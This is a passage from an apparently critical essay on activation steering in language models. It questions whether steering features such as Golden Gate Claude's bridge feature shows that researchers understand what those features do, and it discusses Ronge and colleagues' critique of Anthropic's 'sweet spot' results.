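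The same distinction applies to steering. A vector for honesty might also make a model more cautious. A company that wants fewer false statements may welcome the caution, if it has tested the model widely enough to know what else changed. But a researcher studying how the model represents honesty cannot accept this side effect, because the caution might account for the whole result.

Ronge and colleagues point out that Anthropic's researchers treat steering both as a way to control models and as confirmation that they have interpreted a feature correctly. They also object that the "sweet spot", the range of steering strengths reported for 29 features, shows only where steering did little harm. A feature that did nothing would also pass this test. That is a fair criticism of the accuracy scores, but Anthropic also measured changes in bias and political opinion within that range, and some were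 large.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour reliably even after experiments have confirmed a mechanism's causal role in it. An engineer can also control a behaviour through a mechanism that nobody has identified, just as doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. But that control may fail in unfamiliar conditions, as it did with the vector that made models follow a relevant passage but also copy answers from irrelevant ones.

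In its announcement of Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic treated control over the model as evidence of understanding it. It called the clamp "a precise, surgical change" and said that altering features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand language models. The clamp was precise in that it set one chosen feature, but its effects were much less precise, since the bridge turned up in replies to most questions. The demonstration is good evidence that this feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it doesn't show how much the feature contributes when someone asks the unclamped model for directions to San Francisco.
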